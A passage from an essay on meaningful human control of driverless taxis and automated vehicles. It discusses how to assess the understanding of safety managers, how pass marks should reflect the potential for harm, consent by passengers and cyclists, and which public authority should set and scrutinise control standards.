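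Drivers' lack of understanding may also be somebody else's fault. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a discussion among 11 Dutch driving examiners, who thought nobody was responsible, or felt responsible, for making sure people understood the driver assistance systems in their cars. If the examiners are right, a driver's low score for understanding partly reflects failures by manufacturers and licensing authorities.

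### From drivers to vehicles without them

Both studies concern people who can steer. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't push against the wheel, so several of the simulator's measures have no equivalent there. Asking passengers whether they feel in control wouldn't help much either, because they could feel safe in the orphaned taxi and helpless in a taxi whose company controls it very well.

The studies still have some limited relevance, because they show that researchers can compare what people believe about a machine with what happens when they use it. For a driverless taxi, the most important beliefs are those of the people who approve its software, set its limits and advise it remotely. An assessor could ask a safety manager to predict how the taxi will behave in 50 situations she hasn't seen, then check her predictions in a simulator. If she gets 45 right and knows which kinds of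 street she is unsure about, she has much of the understanding that tracing requires. The assessor could also ask her to have a taxi withdrawn and time how long it takes.

Neither study included cyclists or pedestrians, who would also be useful participants. They could report how closely the taxis pass and whether anyone replies when they complain. Their reports would not settle which reasons the taxis should respond to, but without them a company can hardly claim to know whether its taxis respond to those reasons.

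Most of these methods also come from the university that developed the theory, sometimes from the same researchers. The methods show that people can use the theory to ask detailed questions about a machine. To show that a high score means more than agreement with the theory, researchers would have to find that it predicts something else, such as how quickly a company finds and corrects new faults.

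### How much is enough?

A score needs a pass mark before a regulator can act on it, and the right mark depends partly on the harm a machine can do. A 5 would be too much to demand of a light delivery robot that moves at walking pace, but a 2 would be alarming for a taxi travelling at 100 km/h. The harm also depends on what happens after something goes wrong. Calvert, Johnsen and George (2023), in *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control*, cite a review of 100 shipping accidents which concluded that autonomous ships would probably run aground less often, but that groundings and fires would be worse with nobody aboard to deal with them. So even a machine that rarely fails may need people who can respond quickly when it does, as Cruise's taxi did when a woman was under it.

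How much control is enough also depends on the alternatives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driverless service would kill two people a year in a city where human taxi drivers kill ten. If the city kept the service out for a year while the company improved its control, about eight more people would die. That is a strong reason to accept imperfect control. Santoni de Sio and colleagues also report preliminary findings that human drivers' behaviour doesn't always match their own intentions, and ask why automated systems should have to meet a condition that human drivers fail to meet.

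But human taxis may not be the only alternative. If the company could raise its score from 1 to 3 by training one manager and giving her the authority to stop the fleet, the city should compare the current service with one under that manager. This change would cost very little and cause no delay. A low degree of control is reasonable only when raising it would mean giving up something more important, so a company should make cheap improvements however good its safety record is.

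The estimate of two deaths also depends on the company noticing and correcting any software update that makes the taxis more dangerous. A company with less control is less likely to do this, so the estimate used to justify its lack of control becomes less reliable.

Consent can lower the standard of moral control for some people but not for others. The participants in George and colleagues' experiment signed a consent form, learned beforehand that the car might fail, and could leave at any time. A passenger who books a driverless taxi also accepts some risk, though usually with much less information, while a cyclist in front of the taxi hasn't agreed to any. A company shouldn't be able to use passengers' acceptance of its terms to justify weak control over how its taxis drive around cyclists.

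Asking every cyclist in a city for permission would be impossible, and one refusal could keep the taxis out. A city council or national legislature can consent on the public's behalf, but this consent is weaker because some of those exposed will have voted against it. The consent is more convincing if the body giving it knows how the taxis behave and can withdraw permission later. Where a council has no power over the taxis on its streets, its residents have to rely on whichever authority does.

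Somebody must then choose the pass mark. A taxi company knows the most about its own vehicles, but it benefits from a low mark and generous scoring. Independent engineers could judge how well a manager understands the software, but the pass mark is not purely an engineering decision. Santoni de Sio and colleagues say that which people and which reasons a system should respond to is mostly up to society, and that nobody should standardise the answer once and for all. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025) likewise treats missing control as a problem for regulators as well as for the companies that deploy the vehicles.

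A public authority is therefore the best candidate, provided it can question the company's scores. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the authorities that approve vehicles may be among those responsibility traces back to. If an authority accepts a score of 3 where it could have required a 4, it should be able to explain that choice to an injured cyclist. To do so, it would need staff who understand the taxis, and it would have to publish its reasons before the injury, while it could still choose differently.
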